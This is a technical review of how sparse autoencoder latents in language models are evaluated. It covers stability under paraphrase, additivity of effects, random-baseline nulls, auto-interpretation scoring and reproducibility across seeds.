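A TopK autoencoder generally can't pass the union test. Suppose it allows 32 active latents, and "yellow" and "shovel" each activate 32, sharing 10. The union then contains 54 latents, but at most 32 can fire on "yellow shovel", so recall can't exceed 0.59. The limit also inflates the lost-latent rate. If the adjective adds 8 new latents at the noun, 8 of the noun's original 32 have to drop out, a loss of 25 per cent even if the encoder detects every feature correctly.

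This limit can't be the main reason for the losses in the adjective chains, because designs without it lost latents at similar rates. Because of the limit, though, part of the loss in GPT-2 Small may come from the autoencoder's design.

Allowing more active latents looks like an obvious remedy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that it can make signatures less stable in another way. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and measured how often a latent that was active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. They call this share the latent's sensitivity. They trained TopK autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table gives averages for latents with a density between 0.005 and 0.05, which they call rare:

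| Factor | Settings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents allowed ($k$) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell steadily as $k$ rose and hardly changed with dictionary size. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so reconstruction error would not have revealed the loss of sensitivity.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that many latents only just make the selection. They sorted the active latents into eight equal groups by margin, the distance between a latent's score and the cut-off. In the group closest to the cut-off, 94.1 per cent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent in the group furthest from it. A higher $k$ puts more latents near the cut-off, where a small change in wording can reorder them.

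The average loss across the eight groups is 51 per cent, even though the paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning. This is a reason to expect a substantial baseline in the adjective chains too. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before encoding them, while Bolik and colleagues encoded the noun's tokens. Averaging also gives the autoencoder a kind of input that was absent from its ordinary training.

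In the largest dictionary with $k = 128$, the "rare" category contains about 2,600 of the 11,900 live latents. Nearly three-quarters of the live latents fire even less often and are not part of the result. Changing $k$ also changes how often latents fire, so the category doesn't contain the same kinds of latent at each setting.

TopK selects the $k$ highest scores and then sets any negative ones to zero, so fewer than $k$ latents may be active when $k$ is large. This leaves some room for new latents, but weakly supported latents can still drop out.

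Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a training term that keeps latents active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. In Gemma 2 9B, the sensitivity of rare latents fell slightly.

Much of the gain may have little to do with meaning. A broader measure of how many active latents stay active under paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The gaps that Huang and colleagues report imply that the same measure rose almost as much, from about 0.45 to 0.51, when the paraphrase was of an unrelated text. The repair therefore seems to have made latents more likely to stay active on any text, but hardly more selective for texts with the same meaning.

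### Signature overlap and human categories

Even if individual latents appear and disappear, the overlap between signatures might still reflect similarity of meaning. Bolik and colleagues tested this with data from psychology experiments in which people rated how typical things are of their category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers put each word into the template "This is a ..." and compared its signature with that of its category using Jaccard similarity.

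The resulting rankings had almost no systematic relation to the human ones, and correlations for individual categories scattered around zero. Rankings based on the raw activations showed the same pattern. Neither measure of similarity recovers typicality, so the result doesn't show that the autoencoder discarded it. Signature overlap did follow the similarity of the raw activations fairly well.

Signatures did better at sorting words into categories. Bolik and colleagues scored the groupings with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human categories and about 0 for chance. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, raw activations scored 0.43 and signatures scored 0.30. For Gemma 3 27B, raw activations scored 0.40 and signatures from the best of six autoencoders scored 0.44. Signatures therefore contain information about categories, but in most cases no more than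 raw activations do.

The typicality test is also biased by word length. A word's signature includes every latent that fires on any of its tokens. If a category name has one token and 100 active latents, and a member has two tokens and 200 active latents, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.5, however typical the member is. Using only the last token of each word would reduce this bias.

### Measuring whether effects add up

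Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested effects instead of signatures. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that the best additive description leaves unexplained. They estimated it separately for each prompt:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a number that describes the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.
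2. Find the 16 most strongly active latents at that token. Keep each with a probability of one half, and subtract the contributions of the rest from the activation. The other latents and the reconstruction error stay in place, so keeping all 16 gives back the original activation.
3. Run the remaining layers, record the response and repeat this for 384 random subsets.
4. On 256 of the subsets, fit a first-order model, which consists of a constant and one fixed effect for each latent that was kept.
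5. Predict the responses for the other 128 subsets, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of the true responses.

In symbols, if $g(S)$ is the response when the latents in $S$ are kept and $a(S)$ is the best first-order prediction, then

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}[g(S)]}$$

A value of zero means the effects are perfectly additive. The estimate from the 128 held-out subsets also includes some fitting error.

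An invented example with two latents shows how the calculation works:

| Latents kept | Response | First-order prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The mean response is 1.25 and the variance is 1.1875. The interaction is the amount by which the joint response exceeds the sum of the separate ones, 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Ma and colleagues show that, when each latent is kept half the time, a pair contributes one sixteenth of the square of its average interaction. That is 0.0625 here, which matches the mean squared error in the table. The residual is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 5 per cent of the variance.

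Although the residual is only 5 per cent, adding effects measured one at a time would still give a poor estimate. Removing either latent from the full pair lowers the response by 2, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 4, but the actual drop is 3. The first-order model does better because it gives each latent an effect of 1.5, the average of its effect with the other latent present and with it absent. A low SAR therefore means that a good additive description exists, but finding it may require testing many subsets, not just removing each latent once.

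### Eighteen settings and a rotated basis

Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, factual recall and number comparison, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across the 18 combinations of behaviour and model, the median residual ranged from about 2 to 11 per cent, so individual effects explained most of the variation.

Such a low residual might be due more to the network than to the latents. If the later layers respond almost linearly to changes in the activation, any set of directions will have nearly additive effects. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. These rotated contributions span the same space and have the same sum as the originals, so only how the activation is divided changes.

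The original latents had a lower median residual than their rotated versions in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 and 0.1196. The gap was sometimes tiny, as in number comparison in Mistral, where the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

This is good evidence that the latents' directions matter, but the control is not perfectly matched. In an ordinary subset, each latent is either absent or at its original strength. In a rotated subset, once the rotation is undone, roughly a third of the latents have a negative strength or one greater than the original. An autoencoder never produces negative strengths, and the network may respond less regularly to activations built from these unusual strengths. A stricter control would keep all strengths within the normal range. Autoencoders with frozen random directions would be another comparison.

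The residual also depends on the size and layer of the intervention. Removing only half of each contribution lowered it in eight of nine settings. It was usually lower at later layers, but this was mostly true for the rotated contributions too, which suggests that effects add up better there partly because fewer layers remain. In Gemma 3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20. Any report of the residual therefore needs to include the layer, the number of latents and the strength of the intervention.

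Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. The model ranked held-out subsets by effect size more accurately in all 18 settings, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 terms for randomly chosen groups of three latents helped less in every setting, so the improvement did not come only from making the model more flexible.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of additivity. Across six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, a prompt's reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well the first-order model picked the subset with the largest response.

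### Steering with several latents

Individual effects predicted combined effects much less well when Ma and colleagues added latents to steer a model. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

The first-order model left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and its predicted ranking of combinations had a correlation of 0.5874 with the true ranking. Adding pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.7790 and lowered the unexplained share to 39 per cent. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Pairwise terms made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects, perhaps partly because each subject had only 100 questions.

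Steering may be less additive because a direction added at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, including the layers where the other directions are added. The experiments also differ in that steering pushes the activation beyond its original state instead of removing parts of it, and accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. The results don't separate these possible causes, but they show that a low residual for removing latents at one layer doesn't guarantee that steering effects will add up.

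### Combinations missing from the training data

In all these tests, the autoencoder may have seen the relevant combinations during training. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, withheld some combinations from training. In their simplest example, an artificial dataset pairs feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. After training, they tested whether a classifier could detect feature 1 when it appeared with feature 3. A representation that had merely learned to associate feature 1 with feature 2 would fail this test.

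They compared autoencoders with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code separately for each input. When FISTA had the true dictionary, classifiers using its codes were about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the information needed. Classifiers using autoencoder codes were not consistently better than those using the raw activations.

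Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved recovery of the true features, so the main problem was that the learned directions were wrong. Training the autoencoders on more data did not fix this. A classical method that alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary did better with up to 500 features. It reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. But with 5,000 features, it also failed to learn the right directions.

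If an autoencoder has a composed latent for "blue square" but none for "blue", it may have no good code for a blue triangle if that combination is new. Tests on familiar text can miss this failure.

The experiment used artificial features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. They also tested real activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but only on ordinary classification tasks. In Gemma, the classical method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, raw activations 95.6 and a TopK autoencoder 94.6, but these small differences are weak evidence of how each would handle new combinations.

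An analyst could build a test from natural text by removing from the autoencoder's training data every passage that contains both of two chosen concepts, while keeping passages that contain only one. The analyst could then compare this autoencoder's signatures on the removed passages with those of an autoencoder trained on all the text. The language model would still have been trained on text that combines the concepts, so any difference would come from the autoencoder.

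### How unstable signatures can have additive effects

Losing half the latents in a signature is compatible with finding a residual of 5 per cent. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active in two prompts. Ma and colleagues varied a fixed set of latents that were already active in a single prompt, so their measure doesn't depend on whether those latents fire again when the wording changes.

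The two methods also give different weight to weak latents. Suppose that 100 latents with perpendicular directions fire on a noun, 16 of them at strength 3 and the other 84 at strength 0.3. If an adjective turns off 50 of the weak ones, the lost-latent rate is 50 per cent, even though those 50 supplied only 3 per cent of the reconstruction's squared length. The additivity test uses the 16 strongest latents, all of which still fire in this example.

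Absorption can also change a signature without changing its effects much. The "dog" latent stops firing, but the "labrador" latent still supplies the "dog" direction, so later layers can respond to "dog" much as before. To tell whether a lost latent matters, an analyst can compare the component along its decoder direction before and after the wording changes, instead of checking only whether the latent fires.

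Conversely, the latents for "not" and "good" might both stay active in "not good", so the signature would pass the union test. But their joint effect on the model's next words could still be very different from the sum of their separate effects.

The right test depends on how the latents will be used. Searching for texts by their active latents, counting the latents two domains share, and using one latent as a detector all depend on the same latents staying active when a text is paraphrased or given harmless additions. For these uses, the analyst should measure how often the relevant latents do so. Unstable activation also affects measured density, because a specialised latent close to its threshold may fire on only some of the texts that contain its feature.

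Explaining one output as the sum of several latents' contributions works only if their effects add up on that prompt, so the additivity residual is the relevant check. For steering, testing the intended combination directly is safer, because even pairwise models left much of the variation unexplained.

The pairwise terms could also show how shared and specialised latents work together. An analyst could group the 120 pairs by the densities of their two latents and compare the average squared interactions across groups. If pairs of one dense and one rare latent interact more than other pairs of similar strength, the dense latent may be changing how the network uses the specialised one, which separate descriptions of the two would leave out.

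## Comparing the findings with random baselines and known answers

An analyst can compute a density ranking, a set of clusters or a hierarchy for any dictionary, even one that has learned nothing. Some latents always fire more often than others, and among tens of thousands of latents some pairs always overlap. To judge whether a pattern means anything, the analyst needs to know how strong it would be without the structure it is supposed to reveal. The analyst can estimate this with random baselines, and can test the method on artificial data with known features to see how often it is right.

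### The logic of a null test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. It recommends treating an interpretation as a hypothesis test. The analyst chooses a statistic $T$, such as the average auto-interpretation score or the number of parent-child pairs, and computes it for the real network. The analyst then applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions and counts how many do at least as well:

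$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. With three baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 requires 19 baselines. Training 19 baselines would take nine and a half days on one GPU at 12 hours per autoencoder, which is typical of the experiments below. Most comparisons therefore use a few baselines and look at the size of the gap between the finding and the baselines.

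If the randomised versions score as well as the real one, the score is not evidence that the structure exists. The structure may still exist, but showing that requires other evidence.

Each null removes something different. Freezing part of an autoencoder at random values removes what that part learned, but keeps the network and the text. If the network's weights are randomised instead, the text stays the same but what the network learned is lost. A latent for commas could still appear under both nulls, because commas are common in text regardless of the network. The rotated latents in the additivity test and the non-dense control in the ablate-and-retrain test were also nulls, each designed to answer a single question.

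### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and made about 20 active on each input. In one version, every feature had the same frequency. In the other, frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003 per cent to 6.3 per cent, to imitate the long tail seen in real dictionaries. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the number active per input. A feature counts as recovered here if some decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.35 with the feature.

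When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

With the long tail, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka training shifted recovery slightly towards the middle of the frequency range, but missed some of the most frequent features.

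Training allows this because the most frequent 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, so a dictionary can remove much of the error by representing them well. If the recovered features are exactly the most frequent ones, three of the designs found only features present on at least about 3 per cent of inputs, while TopK found those present on at least about 0.09 per cent. Half of all features are present on less than 0.045 per cent of inputs.

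This is a problem for studying specialised latents, which come from the rare end of the range, where recovery fails. A recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent means about 220 to 290 features were recovered, so most of the 3,200 latents don't correspond to any single feature unless a great many are dead or duplicates. An analyst who sorted such a dictionary by density could classify many of these latents as specialised. The ranking would be fairly trustworthy at the frequent end but not at the rare end.

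It is doubtful how far the exact percentages carry over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues used the usual ratio of 32 latents per dimension, but their artificial task differs in difficulty from a real layer. Suppose every active feature has strength 1. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any other direction has a standard deviation of 0.45. About 40 absent features would then give a reading above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present ones. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 features and 160 active, the standard deviation would be 0.26, and only about 5 absent features would exceed 1, compared with about 80 of the 160 present ones. The artificial task is therefore much harder in this respect than a real layer with randomly oriented features would be, although it is easier in another respect because its features occur independently.

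*SynthSAEBench* is a more structured test. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings can't fire together. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own. When each latent was scored as a detector of a single feature, the best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The real gap is probably wider, because the autoencoder's score is averaged over latents, so features that no latent represents don't lower it.

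In the same benchmark, matching-pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction, measured by variance explained, but recovered features badly. When the features overlapped more, these autoencoders explained even more variance but recovered the features less well.

The two studies differ on which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and measured the cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent. At an L0 of 20, TopK had the highest average, 0.644, and Matryoshka the lowest, 0.309. In the benchmark's own experiments, which did not include plain TopK, Matryoshka recovered features best. The training settings and the recovery measures both differ, so the ranking is unsettled. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the designs that explained more variance also recovered features better. But high explained variance did not guarantee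 good recovery, since BatchTopK explained 80 per cent of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.322.

Researchers can also use known features to test the metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the same artificial data and compared their scores on standard evaluations with how well they had recovered the true directions. Sparse probing, measured as the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with recovery when the target was one feature that the dictionary had room for. Spurious correlation removal, which deletes the latents tied to an unwanted attribute and measures how much less biased a classifier becomes, did worse. It gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting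 latents harms one classifier without harming the others, had almost no correlation with recovery at its usual setting. On a real model, its score even fell during training when 50 or more latents were deleted. Some of the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders comes from these last two kinds of test and is therefore weak.

### Frozen dictionaries on a real model

For a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues used baselines instead of known features. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and compared it with three versions that had the same data and settings:

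- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values. The encoder learns freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random. The activation thresholds and the decoder are learned.

The soft-frozen version is based on an observation about ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, though most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that most of the autoencoder's performance comes from small adjustments to random directions.

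Their headline result is that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language stays the same. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

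| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline score of 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The headline interpretability score also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, although the body of the paper gives that score as 0.88. No single baseline keeps up on every measure, since the soft-frozen decoder is 6 points behind on probing and the frozen decoder is 17 points behind on editing.

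The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If a latent starts at the random direction $r$, training can move it as far as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of training's choosing. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would reach about 0.09. Several latents can do better together. If four of them lean towards the same $u$ and fire equally strongly, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with it, because the random parts point in different directions and add up more slowly.

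Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature falls within any latent's permitted range is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the good scores can't come from meaningful directions. The calculation shows that no latent can point exactly along such a feature, but it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6 between the two, which would be a substantial amount of learning.

They also tightened the constraint, and the results differed between editing and probing. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can lean by at most 0.31, yet editing still scored 0.681, compared with 0.562 when latents had the same kind of random start but could not move. That small lean closes about three-quarters of the gap to the trained autoencoder, which suggests that editing depends on learned directions. Probing showed no such benefit, scoring 0.669 with the directions fully frozen and between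 0.637 and 0.659 with the three soft constraints.

Another problem with editing is that its score averages how often the target changes and how often everything else stays the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 at layer 19 of the same model and 0.533 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The baselines come close to the trained autoencoder there mainly because editing hardly works with any dictionary.

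Random baselines challenge probing and interpretability scores more strongly, but the choice of baseline matters. Both scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. The table's frozen decoder is also only partly random, since its directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. When directions were drawn uniformly instead, probing fell to 0.669. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these metrics. Freezing it lowered the probing score by 8 points, and only about 30 per cent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is still more than one might expect from random directions. A random direction can separate groups of similar activations, so some of the interpretability must already be in the activations before the autoencoder is trained.

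Across two designs, three sites and five baseline variants, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall result. Each group had only three seeds, so the non-significant differences are weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well. Small gaps may also be evaluation noise. Chanin evaluated one released Gemma autoencoder five times and estimated that a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 for one-latent probing or 0.016 for auto-interpretation. By that rough standard, the headline gap in interpretability is reliable, but the one in probing is not.

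The remaining conclusion is narrower than the headline claim but still important. A dictionary whose directions are mostly or entirely random can reach a probing accuracy of 0.7 or an interpretability score of 0.88, so neither result shows that the latents are the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

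### Randomly initialised transformers

Freezing the dictionary leaves the network intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the opposite and trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

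| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | Everything, as it was before training began |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Every weight, drawn with the mean and variance of the trained matrix it replaces |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, except that the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back stay trained |
| Noise control | The input vectors only, drawn afresh for each token, in a trained network |

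For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and tested the descriptions by "fuzzing", in which a language model is given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

In many settings the fuzzing scores of the random networks were close to those of the trained one, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The results were similar for a second test, in which the language model picks out passages where a feature fires, and for explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The match was closest in large models, while in the smallest, Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also measured how much of the model's predictive ability remains after reconstruction,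 but this measure is meaningful only for the trained network, because a random network predicts badly to begin with.

The noise control suggests the cause. A random network still receives the same vector every time the word "small" occurs, and its layers don't entirely scramble it, so an autoencoder can learn an easily described latent for "small". If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, the same sparse code with different directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random network with a nonlinearity made its outputs easier to encode sparsely, even when the inputs were plain noise. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or partly create it.

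Trained and random networks differ in what their latents respond to. Heap and colleagues used the token entropy of a latent's strongest examples, weighted by activation, as a rough measure of abstractness. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way, because most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

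Entropy is a useful sign that a latent is abstract only when combined with the interpretability score, since the noise control had the highest entropy of all. In random networks, latents that fired on many tokens were generally harder to describe. Only the trained network had a group of latents that fired on varied tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Even the combined measure would miss a latent such as the one for the percent sign, which fires across many subjects but on a narrow range of tokens.

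Heap and colleagues studied a single family of models, and their result concerns averages, which most papers report. They don't claim that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones.

### What auto-interpretation scores leave out

The descriptions can also make latents that fire on a single token seem to represent general concepts. One latent in a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B fires on "Stark", and its top examples concern the town of Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Its description, however, is about individuals or entities with authority over something. Similarly, a latent for the token "tasks" has a description about responsibilities and jobs in professional settings.

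Auto-interpretation scores often miss such errors because the test is too easy. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 random passages on which it does not. Suppose a latent fires only on "labrador" but is described as "dogs". If one random passage in a hundred mentions another breed, the description will lead to a wrong prediction on an average of about half a passage out of the 50, so the expected accuracy is 99.5 per cent. The correct description, "labradors", could score only half a percentage point higher. Scores of this kind therefore can't be used to distinguish a parent latent from its child, as a study of shared and specialised latents must.

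The remedy is to choose harder negatives. For a proposed "dog" latent, the test set should include passages about poodles and terriers on which the latent does not fire, if there are any. For a proposed "labrador" latent, it should include passages about other dogs. A language model can write a broader and a narrower alternative to each description, and the analyst can report which of the three descriptions best predicts when the latent fires.

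### Applying the nulls to shared and specialised latents

Neither study tested density rankings, hierarchies or clusters, but their baselines suit all three. The choice depends on what the claim credits with the structure:

| Claim | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| The network learned features with very different frequencies | Re-randomised network, same text |
| Training the autoencoder produced the specialised latents | Frozen encoder |
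| Decoder directions form families | Frozen decoder, with random directions that match the activations' covariance |
| General latents fire whenever specific ones do | Each latent's firings shuffled between documents, and a re-randomised network |

The rest of the procedure is the same for each claim.

1. Train the baseline on the same text, with the same dictionary size, number of training tokens and L0. Matching L0 matters most for density rankings. For the soft-frozen decoder, state the permitted cosine and don't describe the result as random.
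2. Run the whole analysis on the baseline, including the thresholds, the removal of rare latents and the automatic descriptions. A filter that creates links or clusters will then create them in both.
3. Report the result for the trained dictionary, the result for the baseline and the difference. Suppose the trained dictionary has 400 parent-child links, and dictionaries for 19 re-randomised networks have 310 on average and never more than 345. The p-value is 0.05, and the evidence for learned hierarchy is an excess of about 90 links, not 400.
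4. Raise the cut-off before naming individual links. The excess of 90 doesn't show which links are the learned ones. If a stricter cut-off leaves 120 links in the trained dictionary and an average of 12 in the baselines, about one in ten of the remaining links could be of the kind that random networks produce.
5. For density rankings, compare what the latents respond to as well as how many there are. A token that makes up 5 per cent of the text can give even a random network a latent with a density of 0.05. The trained network should have frequent latents that fire on varied tokens and still fit a description.
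6. Test the same method on artificial data with a known hierarchy and a long tail of frequencies. Divide the latents into bands by density, and report for each band what share match a true feature and what share of the true features have a match. If recovery collapses below a certain density, treat specialised latents rarer than that as unverified, however convincing their examples look.

The two re-randomised networks can also help show where a hierarchy comes from. Random embeddings would place "labrador" near "dog" only by chance, but trained embeddings may already place them close together. If the links between dog breeds and "dog" appear when only the embeddings are trained, they need not come from anything the later layers compute. If they appear only in the fully trained network, the later layers are the more likely source.

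## Repeating the analysis with other seeds and other models

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights, so training with another seed on the same network, text and settings produces a different dictionary. A specialised latent, or a link between a general latent and a specific one, may appear in one run but not another. Comparisons between two networks have a similar problem, because a latent can seem to belong to only one network even when both represent the same thing.

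### Matching latents between two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore calculate the cosine similarity between every latent in one run and every latent in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They do this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as reproduced if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

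EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, explains the threshold of 0.7 in a blog post. Latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of 0.72, while those with different partners averaged 0.33. The threshold excludes more than 99 per cent of the latents with different partners. It is also far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

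Even so, 0.7 is a loose standard, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the absorption example, the combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the pure child direction, so a "labrador" latent in one run could match a latent in another run that stands for "dog" and "labrador" together. The encoder condition can be too strict. If a "dog" latent has absorbed two children in one run and none in the other, its decoder direction is the same in both, but its encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.58. A general latent can then count as unmatched even though it appears in both runs.

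A simpler method compares each latent with its most similar counterpart and lets several latents share one. It needs less time and memory than the Hungarian algorithm, which took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for 131,000 latents. The two methods usually give almost the same result, but they can diverge. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent met the strict criterion.

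Some studies, including this one, ignore the sign of the cosine. This is risky for the antipodal pairs common among dense latents, because a latent for "early in the sentence" could then match one for "late in the sentence".

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose compared two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, and found that 42 per cent of the latents met the criterion. The EleutherAI post gives 53 per cent for the same layer, dictionary size and criterion, so the share can vary this much between apparently identical experiments. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, it was about 30 per cent.

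Within Pythia-160M, the share fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once, but rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the final layer.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason runs differ. It could plausibly contribute, since different child latents could absorb a parent's direction in different runs. But absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, and both of these changes made the runs agree more.

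Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each run, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched after comparison with the other eight. Some latents must therefore be much easier to reproduce than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95, matching latents by decoder direction alone. The average was about 75 per cent, with many latents near 100 per cent, a smaller group near zero and few in between. The smaller dictionary and looser criterion may explain part of the difference from Pythia.

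They also compared designs at similar levels of sparsity:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
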